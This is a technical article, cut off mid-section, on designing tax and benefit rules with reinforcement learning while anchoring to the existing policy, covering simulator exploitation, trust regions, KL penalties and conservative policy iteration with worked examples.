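# Conservative policy improvement anchored to the status quo policy

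## Rules optimized in a simulator and the existing rule as an anchor

Conservative policy improvement anchored to the status quo is a way of designing taxes, benefits and other public rules by computer while keeping the new rule close to the one in force. An optimizer tries candidate rules in a simulator, a computer model of people and an economy, and looks for the rule under which the simulated society does best. The existing rule is the anchor. Depending on the method, the optimizer may move only a limited distance from it, is penalized for moving, or must show that the move does no harm. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, and is related to older work in the economics of small reforms.

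The reason to hold the optimizer back is that every simulator is wrong somewhere. A search through millions of rules tends to end at rules whose benefits the simulator overestimates, because those errors raise their scores. This is called simulator exploitation, and the gain from the errors does not appear once a government adopts the rule. A strong search and an imperfect model are enough to cause it, even without bad intent or a bug.

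### How a planner learns a rule

Reinforcement learning breaks a decision problem into steps. At each step the decision-maker observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The situation then changes, partly because of the action. For a government that sets taxes, the situation might be this year's incomes and the action next year's tax rates. The reward is usually the change in some measure of social welfare, as in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021).

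A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It may be deterministic, like a tax table, or give a probability for each possible action. Trott and colleagues point out that the word is awkward here, because in public life it means what a government decides, but in machine learning any actor has a policy, including a simulated worker deciding how many hours to work.

The value of a policy is the total reward that it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less:

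$$V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $x$ is the starting situation, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between zero and one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and yearly steps, a gain of 100 next year counts as 90, and the same gain in ten years counts as about 35. The planner starts with nearly random choices, runs the simulation many times, and shifts probability towards the actions that led to more reward than it had learned to predict.

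### A planner without an anchor

The AI Economist, a project of the software company Salesforce, made this idea well known. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which four or ten simulated workers gather wood and stone on a grid, trade, and build houses for money. A planner sets a marginal tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's reward is either a sum of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to the poor, or the product of equality and productivity.

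The workers learn to maximize their own utility under whatever taxes they face, while the planner learns which taxes lead to high welfare once the workers have responded. Learning both at once is unstable because a change in taxes changes which behavior is best for the workers, and a change in their behavior changes which taxes are best. To address this, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, use three training phases. The workers train first without taxes, then under nearly random taxes, and finally alongside the planner as it learns too.

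The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that gives optimal tax rates based on the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's incomes respond to taxation. In a simple one-step economy, where the formula should be right, the planner found nearly the same schedule. In the richer economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on the weighted sum of utilities and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the margins were 2% and 8.6%. The planner's schedule in the four-worker economy was unlike any familiar tax system, with marginal rates highest on middle incomes and lowest in the brackets just below and just above them.

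The search did not refer to existing law. In the one-step economy, the planner could set any rate from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A stylized US federal schedule served only as a comparison, and Zheng and colleagues say they had no prior reason to expect it to maximize welfare. They write that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and they call for simulations fitted to real data and policies that are robust to differences between simulation and reality.

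An earlier experiment, reported in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), gives some idea of that gap. Among simulated workers, a learned tax schedule achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the Saez formula. When paid participants played a version of the simulation as an online game, the trade-off under a learned schedule was similar to that under the Saez schedule, although the learned schedule did better on the welfare measure that favors the poor. One online game is weak evidence about real economies, but the simulated advantage in the trade-off did not carry over even to people playing much the same game.

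### Where a simulator is least tested

Suppose a tax at 30% raises 30 units of revenue from a base of 100. An analyst has data for rates between 25% and 35% and fits a straight line in which each extra point of tax shrinks the base by about 0.71 units. The true base follows a curve, proportional to the square root of the share that taxpayers keep. Between 25% and 35% the line and the curve differ by less than a tenth of a unit, so no plausible data set would be enough to distinguish them. An optimizer using the line will choose a rate of 85% and predict revenue of 51.6. True revenue at that rate is 39.3, and the true maximum is 46.0, at a rate of 67%. If the optimizer could move the rate at most ten points from 30%, it would choose 40% and predict 37.1, against a true 37.0.

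In the example, anchoring to the existing rule makes the simulated gain more reliable but forgoes some revenue. Near the existing rule, the simulated gain is almost exactly the real one, while far from it a quarter of the reported revenue would not be collected. Even so, the reckless rule raises more than the cautious one. A further fall of only 6% in the tax base at the high rate, for example from income moving abroad, would reverse that order, but the analyst has no data on whether this would happen.

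The same pattern appears in work with real data. Trott and colleagues built a simulator of the US economy during the Covid-19 pandemic and fitted it to 2020 data, which reflect outcomes under the policies governments actually followed. The federal government actually paid citizens $630 billion. The learned federal policy spent $35 billion on average, and when the researchers quadrupled the weight the federal government puts on health relative to the economy, it spent $4.4 trillion. Both figures are far from anything in the record. The simulator also largely assumes the economic effect of subsidies, adding them directly to a state's output. The researchers rescaled two of the model's main responses, how strongly unemployment and infections react to restrictions, and the gains survived most settings. This tests for errors in the strength of responses the model already includes, but not for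 responses it leaves out.

The Lucas critique, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, gives a reason to expect such gaps. Statistical relations in past data partly reflect how people behaved under the rules of the time. When the rules change, people behave differently and the old relations no longer hold.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework escapes the critique because the simulated workers relearn their behavior under each new tax. This seems half right, since the workers do adapt, but only with the preferences, skills and possible actions that the designers gave them. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the welfare ranking in this result depends on workers having no responses outside the modeled set of actions. The simulated workers can shift income between tax years, and some learned to do so, but they can't emigrate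 or hire an accountant.

Common habits in reinforcement learning make a simulator's errors easy to overlook. Rawat uses "simulator omnipotence" to describe a researcher's control over the process that generates the data and ability to produce millions of runs easily. More runs give a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator but no information about its errors. The survey also reports a later tax planner whose schedule raised simulated output per head nineteen-fold over the 2022 US federal schedule. No country has become nineteen times richer by changing its income tax, so the figure probably reflects the simulator more than the effects of taxation.

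### Two forms of the anchored problem

Write $\pi_0$ for the status quo policy, $\hat W(\pi)$ for the simulated welfare of a policy $\pi$, and $D(\pi,\pi_0)$ for a measure of the distance between the two policies. One form of the anchored problem sets a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \hat W(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta$$

The policies within distance $\delta$ make up a trust region, inside which the optimizer may choose freely. The other form sets a price:

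$$\max_{\pi}\ \hat W(\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the simulated welfare that a policy must gain to justify one more unit of distance. The penalized problem has a closed-form solution for some distances, the best known being KL divergence.

In well-behaved problems, a limit and a penalty are interchangeable, since for each limit some penalty weight leads to the same policy. They lead to different policies when the simulator is badly wrong. In the straight-line tax model, a penalty on the squared distance from 30% can be weighted so that the optimizer picks 40%, just as it would under a ten-point limit. If an error then inflates every simulated revenue figure tenfold, the optimizer still picks 40% under the limit but picks 68% under the penalty, because the inflated revenue outweighs the penalty. A penalty is therefore weakest against the largest errors. A limit protects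 against them but also blocks large improvements that are real.

The penalty has a simple justification all the same. Let $W$ be true welfare, and suppose that the simulator is exact at the status quo and that its error grows by at most $c$ for each unit of distance. Then

$$W(\pi)-W(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \hat W(\pi)-\hat W(\pi_0)-c\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

An optimizer that sets $\lambda=c$ maximizes the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the gain over the status quo. The status quo scores zero on that side, so the chosen policy can't do worse than the status quo. This guarantee depends on $c$, which someone must set by judgment because it describes the simulator's errors in the region where there are no data to measure them.

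### Turning a law into an anchor

Trott and colleagues write that real policy should perhaps not change "too often or too dramatically", such as by doubling tax rates, and that a designer can limit such changes by penalizing or blocking certain actions. This requires a way to measure how far a proposed law is from the existing one, and the distance measures most common in machine learning do not fit laws very well.

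The usual measure of how far a new policy departs from the old one is KL divergence, which is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. It works when the old policy gives every action some probability, as the pandemic policies of Trott and colleagues do for all ten levels of restriction. But a tax schedule is deterministic. If it sets a rate of 30%, that rate has probability one and every other rate has probability zero. Choosing any other rate puts a zero in the denominator, so the divergence is infinite whether the new policy chooses 30.1% or 95%.

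One way out is to smooth the law by replacing the fixed rate with a probability distribution around it. If the old and new rates, $\tau_0$ and $\tau$, both become normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence between them is $(\tau-\tau_0)^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ at two points, a one-point change has a divergence of 0.125 and a ten-point change has a divergence of 12.5. The result depends heavily on the kind of smoothing. If the analyst instead takes 5% of the probability away from the legal rate and spreads it evenly over the 21 possible rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five, every other rate has the same divergence from the law, about 6.0. A move from 30% to 35% then counts as just as large as a move to 95%. The law specifies neither spread, so the analyst has to choose one.

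The alternative is to measure distance in the parameters of the rule, for example as the largest change in any bracket's rate. This is cruder, but officials and voters can understand it. It also suits the problem better than one might expect. When Gasztowtt and colleagues blanked out everything that the AI Economist's planner observes about the economy, its performance did not suffer. In that environment, then, a fixed schedule does as well as a neural network that responds to conditions, so comparing it with existing law only requires comparing two short lists of numbers. But a list of rates doesn't show how many people each rate affects. A five-point change to the rate of a crowded bracket is a larger reform than the same change to an empty one, and measures based on occupancy, or time spent in each situation, can capture this difference.

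A reform can also be close to the existing rule in two different senses. Suppose the present rate is 30% and the proposed rate is 50%. Scaling the reform to one tenth gives everyone a rate of 32%, while mixing it in at one tenth gives one person in ten the 50% rate and leaves everyone else at 30%. The average rate is the same, but the two reforms rely on different parts of the simulator. Under scaling, everyone stays near rates for which there are data, perhaps near enough to go on behaving as before. Under mixing, a few people face a rate that may lie well outside the data. But any harm is limited to those few, and the government learns how people respond to the full reform, which it can't learn by observing them at 32%.

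Mixing also creates problems for a public rule. Two people with equal incomes may owe different taxes, which is hard to defend except in a pilot or trial. If a lottery picks people's rates only after they have earned their income, they will respond to the odds, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a settled rate of 50%. Mixing also doesn't solve the problem with KL divergence. A deterministic law gives the new rate zero probability, so a policy that gives that rate even a one-in-a-thousand chance has infinite divergence from the law.

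Anchoring to the status quo assumes that the status quo is known. The written law may differ from the policy as applied because officials use discretion, some people never claim what they are due, and enforcement is uneven. The applied policy produced the real outcomes to which a simulator is fitted, so an anchor set at the written law can be some distance from the data.

Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, studied the general form of this problem, in which a learner has records of situations and actions but not the rule behind them. Their estimate is a simple count. If officials took an action in 30 of the 100 recorded cases of a certain situation, the estimated policy gives it a probability of 0.3. They then take any learning method that comes with a guarantee of doing at most $\zeta$ worse than a known baseline, run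 it with the estimate instead, and prove that the guarantee survives with a larger allowance:

$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $N$ is the number of recorded histories. The chance that the guarantee fails also rises by $2\delta'$. The argument splits the result into the improvement over the estimated baseline and the difference between the estimated and true baselines, then bounds each.

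The extra term halves when the records quadruple, but it starts large. With ten situations, five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\delta'$ at 0.05, the term is 18% of the highest value any policy could reach when there are ten thousand histories, and 1.8% when there are a million. These figures are for the worst case, and in their experiments Simão and colleagues found little loss compared with knowing the baseline. Where the records hold no cases of a situation, the method assumes that all actions were equally likely. This would need changing for public rules, because the text of the law would surely be a better guess.

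### Simulated planners that start from existing rules

Some recent tax planners start from existing law. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play both a tax planner and 100 workers, whose skills and biographies follow US census data. The planner proposes schedules that the paper describes as anchored to the US federal brackets. Workers choose their weekly hours over a simulated tax year of 128 steps, about as long as their behavior takes to settle. The planner then sees the results and adjusts the rates in seven brackets. Welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's pre-tax income.

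The learned schedule raised welfare by 93% over the statutory US rates. A version of the Saez approach, which searched a grid of small changes for the best schedule, raised it by 114%. Gains this large call for some suspicion, and one possible source is the utility that workers lose when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. The language model judges whether each worker is satisfied, and the researchers set the loss so that a mismatch in one bracket halves a worker's utility. Making dissatisfied workers satisfied could therefore account for most of a 93% gain by itself, and their satisfaction depends on how an 8-billion-parameter model responds to a short invented biography.

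The anchor in this design fixes the income brackets but does not keep the rates near US rates. Karten and colleagues clip each yearly change in a rate to 20 points in either direction to avoid "unrealistically large moves and high variance". They specify no limit on the total distance from the US schedule, and the planner may even start from a flat tax. A standard run of 3,000 steps covers 23 tax years, and five moves of 20 points would take a rate from zero to 100%. Each move is measured from the previous simulated schedule. Moving an anchor makes sense when a government has adopted the last rule and observed the results. Here the reference point moves without new evidence from outside the simulator, so the limit on each step does little to prevent the planner from exploiting the simulator.

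*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the status quo an even smaller role. A language model sets seven bracket rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months, and the US income tax serves only as one of three baselines.

*Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design Under Uncertainty* (Faiud, Shianifar and colleagues, 2026) studies solar subsidies for Irish dairy farms. It comes closer to using an anchor but does not quite have one. Each year for 16 years, a planner sets three instruments: a grant of up to 60% of the cost, a loan rate between zero and 8%, and a price for surplus electricity between 0.1 and 0.3. Faiud and colleagues chose these ranges to match existing and plausible support schemes. The planner's reward rises with the number of farms that install panels, and falls with public cost and with how much the instruments change from the year before.

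Neither the ranges nor the penalty on change limits the distance from existing policy. The ranges exclude extreme values but favor no point within them. In the policy that the researchers call balanced, which reached about 3,495 farms for 22.5 million euros, the grant and the electricity price both rose to their upper bounds while the loan rate fell towards zero. Because all three instruments finished at the edge of their ranges, the choice of ranges determined much of the result, and Faiud and colleagues caution that such policies hold only within the specified ranges. The penalty on change compares the first year with the bottom of every range, which means no grant, the lowest electricity price and, oddly, the most generous loan. It would be close to a real anchor if it compared the first year with Ireland's current terms instead. When an instrument only rises or only falls, its yearly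 changes add up to the whole distance it has moved, so the penalty would then apply to the full distance from the status quo.

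## Mixing a new rule into the old one in small steps

The simplest way to stay close to an existing rule is to go on using it most of the time. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method on this idea, which they named conservative policy iteration, and worked out how large a share a new rule can take over while still guaranteeing an improvement. The learner has a current policy $\pi$ and a candidate $\pi'$ that looks better. Instead of switching, it mixes the candidate in:

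$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid x)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid x)$$

In every situation $x$, the new policy follows the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. If the old tax rate is 30% and the candidate rate is 50%, a person is taxed at 50% with probability $\alpha$ and at 30% otherwise, rather than at a rate in between.

### Why switching outright can backfire

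In the greedy update, a bolder alternative, the learner estimates the total reward that follows each action and from then on always takes the action with the highest estimate. This never makes a policy worse if the estimates are exact. If they are wrong by up to $e$, the standard guarantee limits the loss to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. The bound has a factor of two because the estimate may be too high for the new action and too low for the old one, and it is divided by $1-\gamma$ because the learner can repeat the mistake in every later period. With $\gamma=0.9$ and errors of up to 1% of the highest possible value, the bound is 18% of that value.

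Take a tax authority that can either enforce the law as usual or declare an amnesty for evaders. The rewards, which are invented, depend on what happened the year before:

| | Usual enforcement | Amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.45 | 1 |
| Year after an amnesty | 0.95 | 0 |

Enforcement works well after an amnesty because the evaders who came forward are now on record. A second amnesty in a row brings in nothing because taxpayers have held back to wait for it. One year of usual enforcement returns things to normal.

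Kakade and Langford multiply every value by $1-\gamma$, so a policy that earns the same reward every year has a value equal to that reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, permanent enforcement is worth 0.45, and a single amnesty followed by a return to enforcement is worth 0.55. An amnesty every year earns 1 in the first year and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 0.1.

A learner trained only on data from the old rule could easily propose the last of these. Under the old rule, no year ever follows an amnesty, so the learner has no data on what a second amnesty does.

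### Where the learner measures the advantage

The advantage $A_\pi(x,a)$ is how much better an action is than what the current policy does on average in the same situation, if the current policy takes over again afterwards. An amnesty has an advantage of 0.1 in an ordinary year and of −0.05 in a year after an amnesty. To judge a whole candidate, Kakade and Langford average over situations and call the result the policy advantage:

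$$\mathbb{A}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(x,a)\big]$$

Here $d_\pi$ is the occupancy measure of the old policy, the discounted share of time spent in each situation under that policy. Under the old rule, every year is ordinary, so the yearly amnesty has a policy advantage of 0.1.

The true effect of a change follows from what is now known as the performance difference lemma. Writing $\eta$ for the value of a policy from its starting point,

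$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_{\text{new}},\;a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[A_\pi(x,a)\big]$$

To prove it, one follows the new policy through time and, at each step, adds and subtracts the old policy's value from that state. Nearly all of these terms cancel, leaving the advantages. The equation is exact for any two policies, however much they differ.

The lemma averages over the *new* policy's occupancy measure, meaning the situations that policy reaches, while the policy advantage averages over the *old* policy's. A permanent amnesty policy spends 10% of its discounted time in ordinary years and 90% in years after an amnesty, so the average advantage in the lemma is $0.1\times0.1-0.9\times0.05=-0.035$. Dividing by 0.1 gives −0.35, exactly the fall in value from 0.45 to 0.1. If the authority mixes in the amnesty policy at rate $\alpha$, the value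 changes by $\alpha-1.35\alpha^2$. Small rates therefore raise the value, a rate of 37% raises it most, and any rate above 74% lowers it.

### The bound and the size of the step

A learner can't usually compute that curve, since it would need to know the advantages in situations that it has never seen. Kakade and Langford prove a lower bound instead:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

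The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the candidate's largest absolute expected advantage in any situation. The first term is the gain predicted from the policy advantage, and the second is a penalty for measuring that advantage in the old policy's situations. The proof considers separately the cases where the new policy has and has not used the candidate by period $t$. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$ it has not, so the situation is distributed as under the old policy and the measured advantage applies. Otherwise the situation could be anything, and the advantage there may fall short of the measured one by up to $2\varepsilon$. Adding up these shortfalls over time gives the penalty.

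For small $\alpha$, the gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, because the harm occurs only when the candidate is used twice, once to bring about an unfamiliar situation and again to act badly in it. A small enough step therefore improves the policy whenever the policy advantage is positive.

Since $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the maximum reward $R$, Kakade and Langford put $R$ in its place and recommend

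$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R},\qquad\text{which guarantees a gain of at least}\quad\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a maximum reward of 1 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the recommended $\alpha$ is $0.1\times0.1/4=0.0025$, so the candidate decides one time in 400. The guaranteed gain is $0.01/8=0.00125$, an eighth of one percent of the highest possible value. Both numbers are small even though an advantage of 0.1 is large, since on this scale it is worth a full year at the maximum reward.

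In the amnesty example, this step is far too cautious. Its true gain is about 0.0025, twice the guarantee, while the best mixture gains 0.185. Much of the caution comes from replacing $\varepsilon$ with $R$. The true $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which would allow an $\alpha$ of 4.6% and guarantee a gain of 0.019. But the authority can't know $\varepsilon$ without knowing how the candidate performs in years that have never happened.

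An amnesty also covers the whole country, so here $\alpha$ is the probability of an amnesty in a given year, not the share of people it covers. An average of one amnesty every 400 years does little expected harm if it goes wrong, but everyone bears the harm in the year it happens.

### The algorithm and where it stops

Conservative policy iteration repeats this step many times. It needs a subroutine that finds a candidate whose policy advantage is within some tolerance $\kappa$ of the best available. It also needs to be able to restart the simulation from situations that the designer chooses. Each round then goes as follows:

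1. The subroutine proposes a candidate.
2. The learner estimates the candidate's policy advantage to within $\kappa/3$, using many restarted runs.
3. If the estimate $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ is below $2\kappa/3$, the learner stops and keeps the current policy.
4. Otherwise it mixes in the candidate with $\alpha=(1-\gamma)(\hat{\mathbb{A}}-\kappa/3)/4R$ and starts the next round.

Subtracting $\kappa/3$ protects against an estimate that is too high. The value rises by at least $\kappa^2/72R$ in each completed round and can't exceed $R$, so the algorithm stops within $72R^2/\kappa^2$ rounds. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $R=1$, that is 7,200 rounds. These guarantees hold with a probability the designer sets in advance, and a higher probability requires more runs.

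When the algorithm stops, no candidate has a policy advantage of $2\kappa$ or more, but the final policy can still be much worse than the best one. The gap is at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest ratio, over all situations, of the time the best policy spends in a situation to the time the final policy spends there. If the best policy spends much of its time in situations that the final policy rarely reaches, this ratio is so large that the bound is useless.

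Kakade and Langford propose restarting from a wide range of states. In the example, starting some runs in a year after an amnesty would reveal the advantage of −0.05 that is hidden under the old rule. Such restarts are possible in a simulator but not in a real country, and their results are only as reliable as the simulator's model of years for which there is no record.

### The simulator error that the theorem leaves out

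The theorem compares two policies in the same environment. If that environment is a simulator, the theorem guarantees a gain only in simulation, and a guarantee for the real world needs another term to account for the difference between the simulator and reality. This term is easy to derive for mixtures.

Suppose that the simulator is exact as long as only the old rule's actions occur, and that it may be wrong in any way from the first candidate action onwards. This is a fair, if slightly generous, picture of a simulator fitted to data from a single rule. Counting periods from zero, the chance that the new policy has used the candidate at least once by the time it collects the reward of period $t$ is $1-(1-\alpha)^{t+1}$. In those cases the simulated reward can be wrong by as much as $R$. In all others it is right. With $\hat\eta$ for the simulated value,

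$$\big|\hat\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\big|\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t R\left[1-(1-\alpha)^{t+1}\right]=\frac{R\,\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}$$

In the worked example this is $0.0025/0.10225$, or about 0.024, which is almost twenty times the guaranteed gain.

The derivation is not needlessly pessimistic. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) bounds the error in a policy's value when a simulator's rewards and transitions are wrong by given amounts. If the rewards are wrong by up to $\alpha$ and each transition misplaces up to $\alpha$ of the probability, the paper's formula gives the same expression for $R=1$. The paper also shows that no smaller bound is possible, using a pair of models that differ in just this way. One of them has a small chance each period of permanently entering a state that gives no reward.

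Something similar could happen with the amnesty. Suppose that a real amnesty convinces honest taxpayers that only fools pay, and revenue drops to zero in the same year and never recovers. At $\alpha=0.0025$ the simulator predicts a gain of 0.0025, and the true result is an expected loss of 0.011. Halving $\alpha$ roughly halves both numbers and leaves the reform just as bad a bargain. One use of the candidate is enough to do this kind of harm, so the harm is proportional to $\alpha$, like the gain. **A smaller step limits the damage from a wrong simulator but can't make the change safe.**

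We can make the same point with a penalty on $\alpha$, the distance from the status quo. The simulator's worst-case error is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$ per unit of distance, which is 10 in the example, while the simulated gain is at most about 1 per unit. An optimizer that penalizes distance at the full worst-case rate will therefore stay at the status quo for every candidate, because a policy advantage can't exceed $R$.

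Justifying a change requires some knowledge of the simulator's errors. Suppose that after the first candidate action the simulated reward is wrong by at most a fraction $b$ of $R$. The error term is then multiplied by $b$. At the recommended step, a gain is still guaranteed if $b$ is below about 5%. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, this threshold rises to a limit of 10%, which is $\mathbb{A}/R$, so taking smaller steps can at most double the error that the guarantee tolerates.

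Real simulators seldom fail completely at the first unfamiliar action. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy and tested it on increasingly different policies. The model's error grew with KL divergence from the data-collecting policy, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data. Their worst-case bound does not take these measurements into account. In the worked example, where the simulator is perfect under the old policy and the policy change is 0.0025, the bound allows an error of 0.1, four times the figure for mixtures. One version of the bound, if taken literally, implies that the model should not be used at all. Janner and colleagues therefore replaced the worst case with the measured growth in error, which made limited use of the model worthwhile. However, measuring that growth required real outcomes under the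 new policies, which for a tax reform would mean enacting them.

The other option is to improve the simulator where an optimizer is likely to exploit it. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They train the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and true value. In control tasks, this cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. This method also depends on real observations, and few tax authorities would let an adversary choose where to collect them.

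### From mixtures to general policies

Mixtures are awkward to use, both in a tax code and on a computer. After a hundred rounds, the policy contains a hundred old candidates, each with its own small probability. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019) note in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* that exact mixing requires storing every earlier value estimate. They instead trained a neural network to imitate the mixture, but the result no longer has Kakade and Langford's guarantees.

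Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, removed the need for mixtures by extending the bound to any new policy. In place of $\alpha$ they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of each action. They take this distance in the situation where it is largest and call it $D$. Their bound is

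$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[A_\pi(x,a)\big]-\frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest advantage of any single action. The structure is the same as before: a gain measured where the old policy goes, and a squared penalty for going elsewhere. Because $D^2$ is never larger than the KL divergence, the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence in its place. A learner that maximizes the right-hand side in every round, with exact advantages, never gets worse.

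The penalty is again very steep. With $\gamma=0.9$, it multiplies $\varepsilon D^2$ by 360, and Schulman and colleagues say that the steps it allows would be very small. The practical algorithm drops the penalty and instead limits the average KL divergence over the situations that the latest policy visits. This allows larger steps, but the proof no longer applies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) later proved that one such step with limit $\delta$ can lose at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the new policy's largest expected advantage in any situation. For $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to 1.27, which guarantees nothing because no policy can be worth more than 1 on that scale.

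The theory allows smaller changes the more weight a decision-maker gives to the distant future. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a theoretical trust-region radius of $(1-\gamma)/8\gamma$ from the 2015 bound. The radius is 1.4% in total variation at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.13% at $\gamma=0.99$, and it vanishes at $\gamma=1$. Under this limit, a government that weighs later years almost as heavily as the present could hardly change anything. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the bound as the starting point for comparing current methods of training language models.

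Like KL divergence, total variation does not distinguish small changes in written law from large ones. A schedule that sets a 30% rate and one that sets a 31% rate never produce the same action, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum.

### Guarantees when the values are approximate

All these results assume that the learner knows the old policy's advantages accurately. In a large problem, the learner has to approximate them with a simplified function, such as a neural network. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the guarantees then often fail. Conservative policy iteration and its descendants need accurate values for essentially every situation and action, including the rare ones.

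Their solution is to estimate a lower bound on the true value. They accept a value estimate $f$ only if adding the next reward to the discounted estimate of what follows never gives a result lower than $f$. Repeating that step can then only raise the estimate, and because the repetition converges to the true value, $f$ cannot exceed it. Among the acceptable estimates at least as high as the last one, the algorithm takes the one furthest from it, so the lower bound never falls. A conservative version then mixes in the greedy candidate at a rate that maximizes a lower bound on the new policy's value.

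Eshwar and colleagues describe these as the first per-step guarantees that hold for arbitrary approximating functions. But the guarantees are for improvement over the old policy's certified floor, not over its true value, which remains unknown. If the status quo is worth 0.45 and its certified floor is 0.30, a new policy worth 0.35 satisfies the guarantee but is worse than the old one. The method can also stop when no acceptable estimate is higher than the last.

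In tests on an inventory problem and a simple chain of 50 states, the greedy version of the method did better on average than the conservative one, and the original conservative policy iteration learned very slowly on the chain. This suggests that the cautious estimates helped more than the cautious steps. The certificate depends on the rewards and transitions used to check it. If these come from a simulator, the certificate gives a floor only for simulated welfare, because it doesn't include a term for the simulator's error.

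### How small steps add up

Conservative policy iteration and trust region policy optimization both measure each step from the latest policy. In a simulator, that policy may be one that no government has tried. If each round mixes in a new candidate rule with a weight of 0.25%, the original rule applies in only half of all cases after 277 rounds and in 8% after 1,000.

By then the bound on the simulator's error has grown from 0.024 to 0.99, nearly the whole range of possible values. The theorem still holds at every step, but it guarantees improvement only in the simulator.

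A limit on KL divergence behaves the same way. In the straight-line tax model, simulated revenue rises up to a rate of 85%, while true revenue peaks at 67%. If we smooth each rate with a standard deviation of two points and limit every step to a divergence of 0.01, each step can move the rate by 0.28 points, and 195 steps lead from 30% to 85%. The divergence between the last rule and the first is 378, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. Over roughly the last 65 steps, simulated revenue keeps rising while true revenue falls.

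Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed this pattern in a simulated swimming robot. They ran trust region policy optimization inside a single learned model, limiting divergence to 0.01 per step. By the end of each round, real performance had fallen even though predicted performance had risen. The small steps had not kept the policy away from regions where the model had little data and overestimated the policy's performance.

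Kurutach and colleagues' remedy was to train several models on the same data and draw each simulated step from one of them at random. They checked the policy after every five updates and ended the round soon after the share of models in which it was improving fell below 70%. Performance improved as they increased the number of models from one to 5, 10 and 20. Using several models catches errors on which the models disagree, but models fitted to the same tax records may all miss the same response. They also collected at least 3,000 new time steps of real data before every round, which no tax authority could do.

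The algorithm in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) also measures each change from the previous round's policy, but it first runs that policy in the real environment and uses the results to estimate the simulator's error for similar policies. A planner that works only in the simulator has no such results, so it also needs a limit on the total distance from the status quo policy.

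## Penalizing divergence from the existing policy

A penalty on distance from the status quo policy counters the drift that small steps allow, because the optimizer pays for the whole distance however many steps it takes. When the distance is KL divergence, the weight $\lambda$ is usually written $\beta$. For a single decision, the optimizer solves

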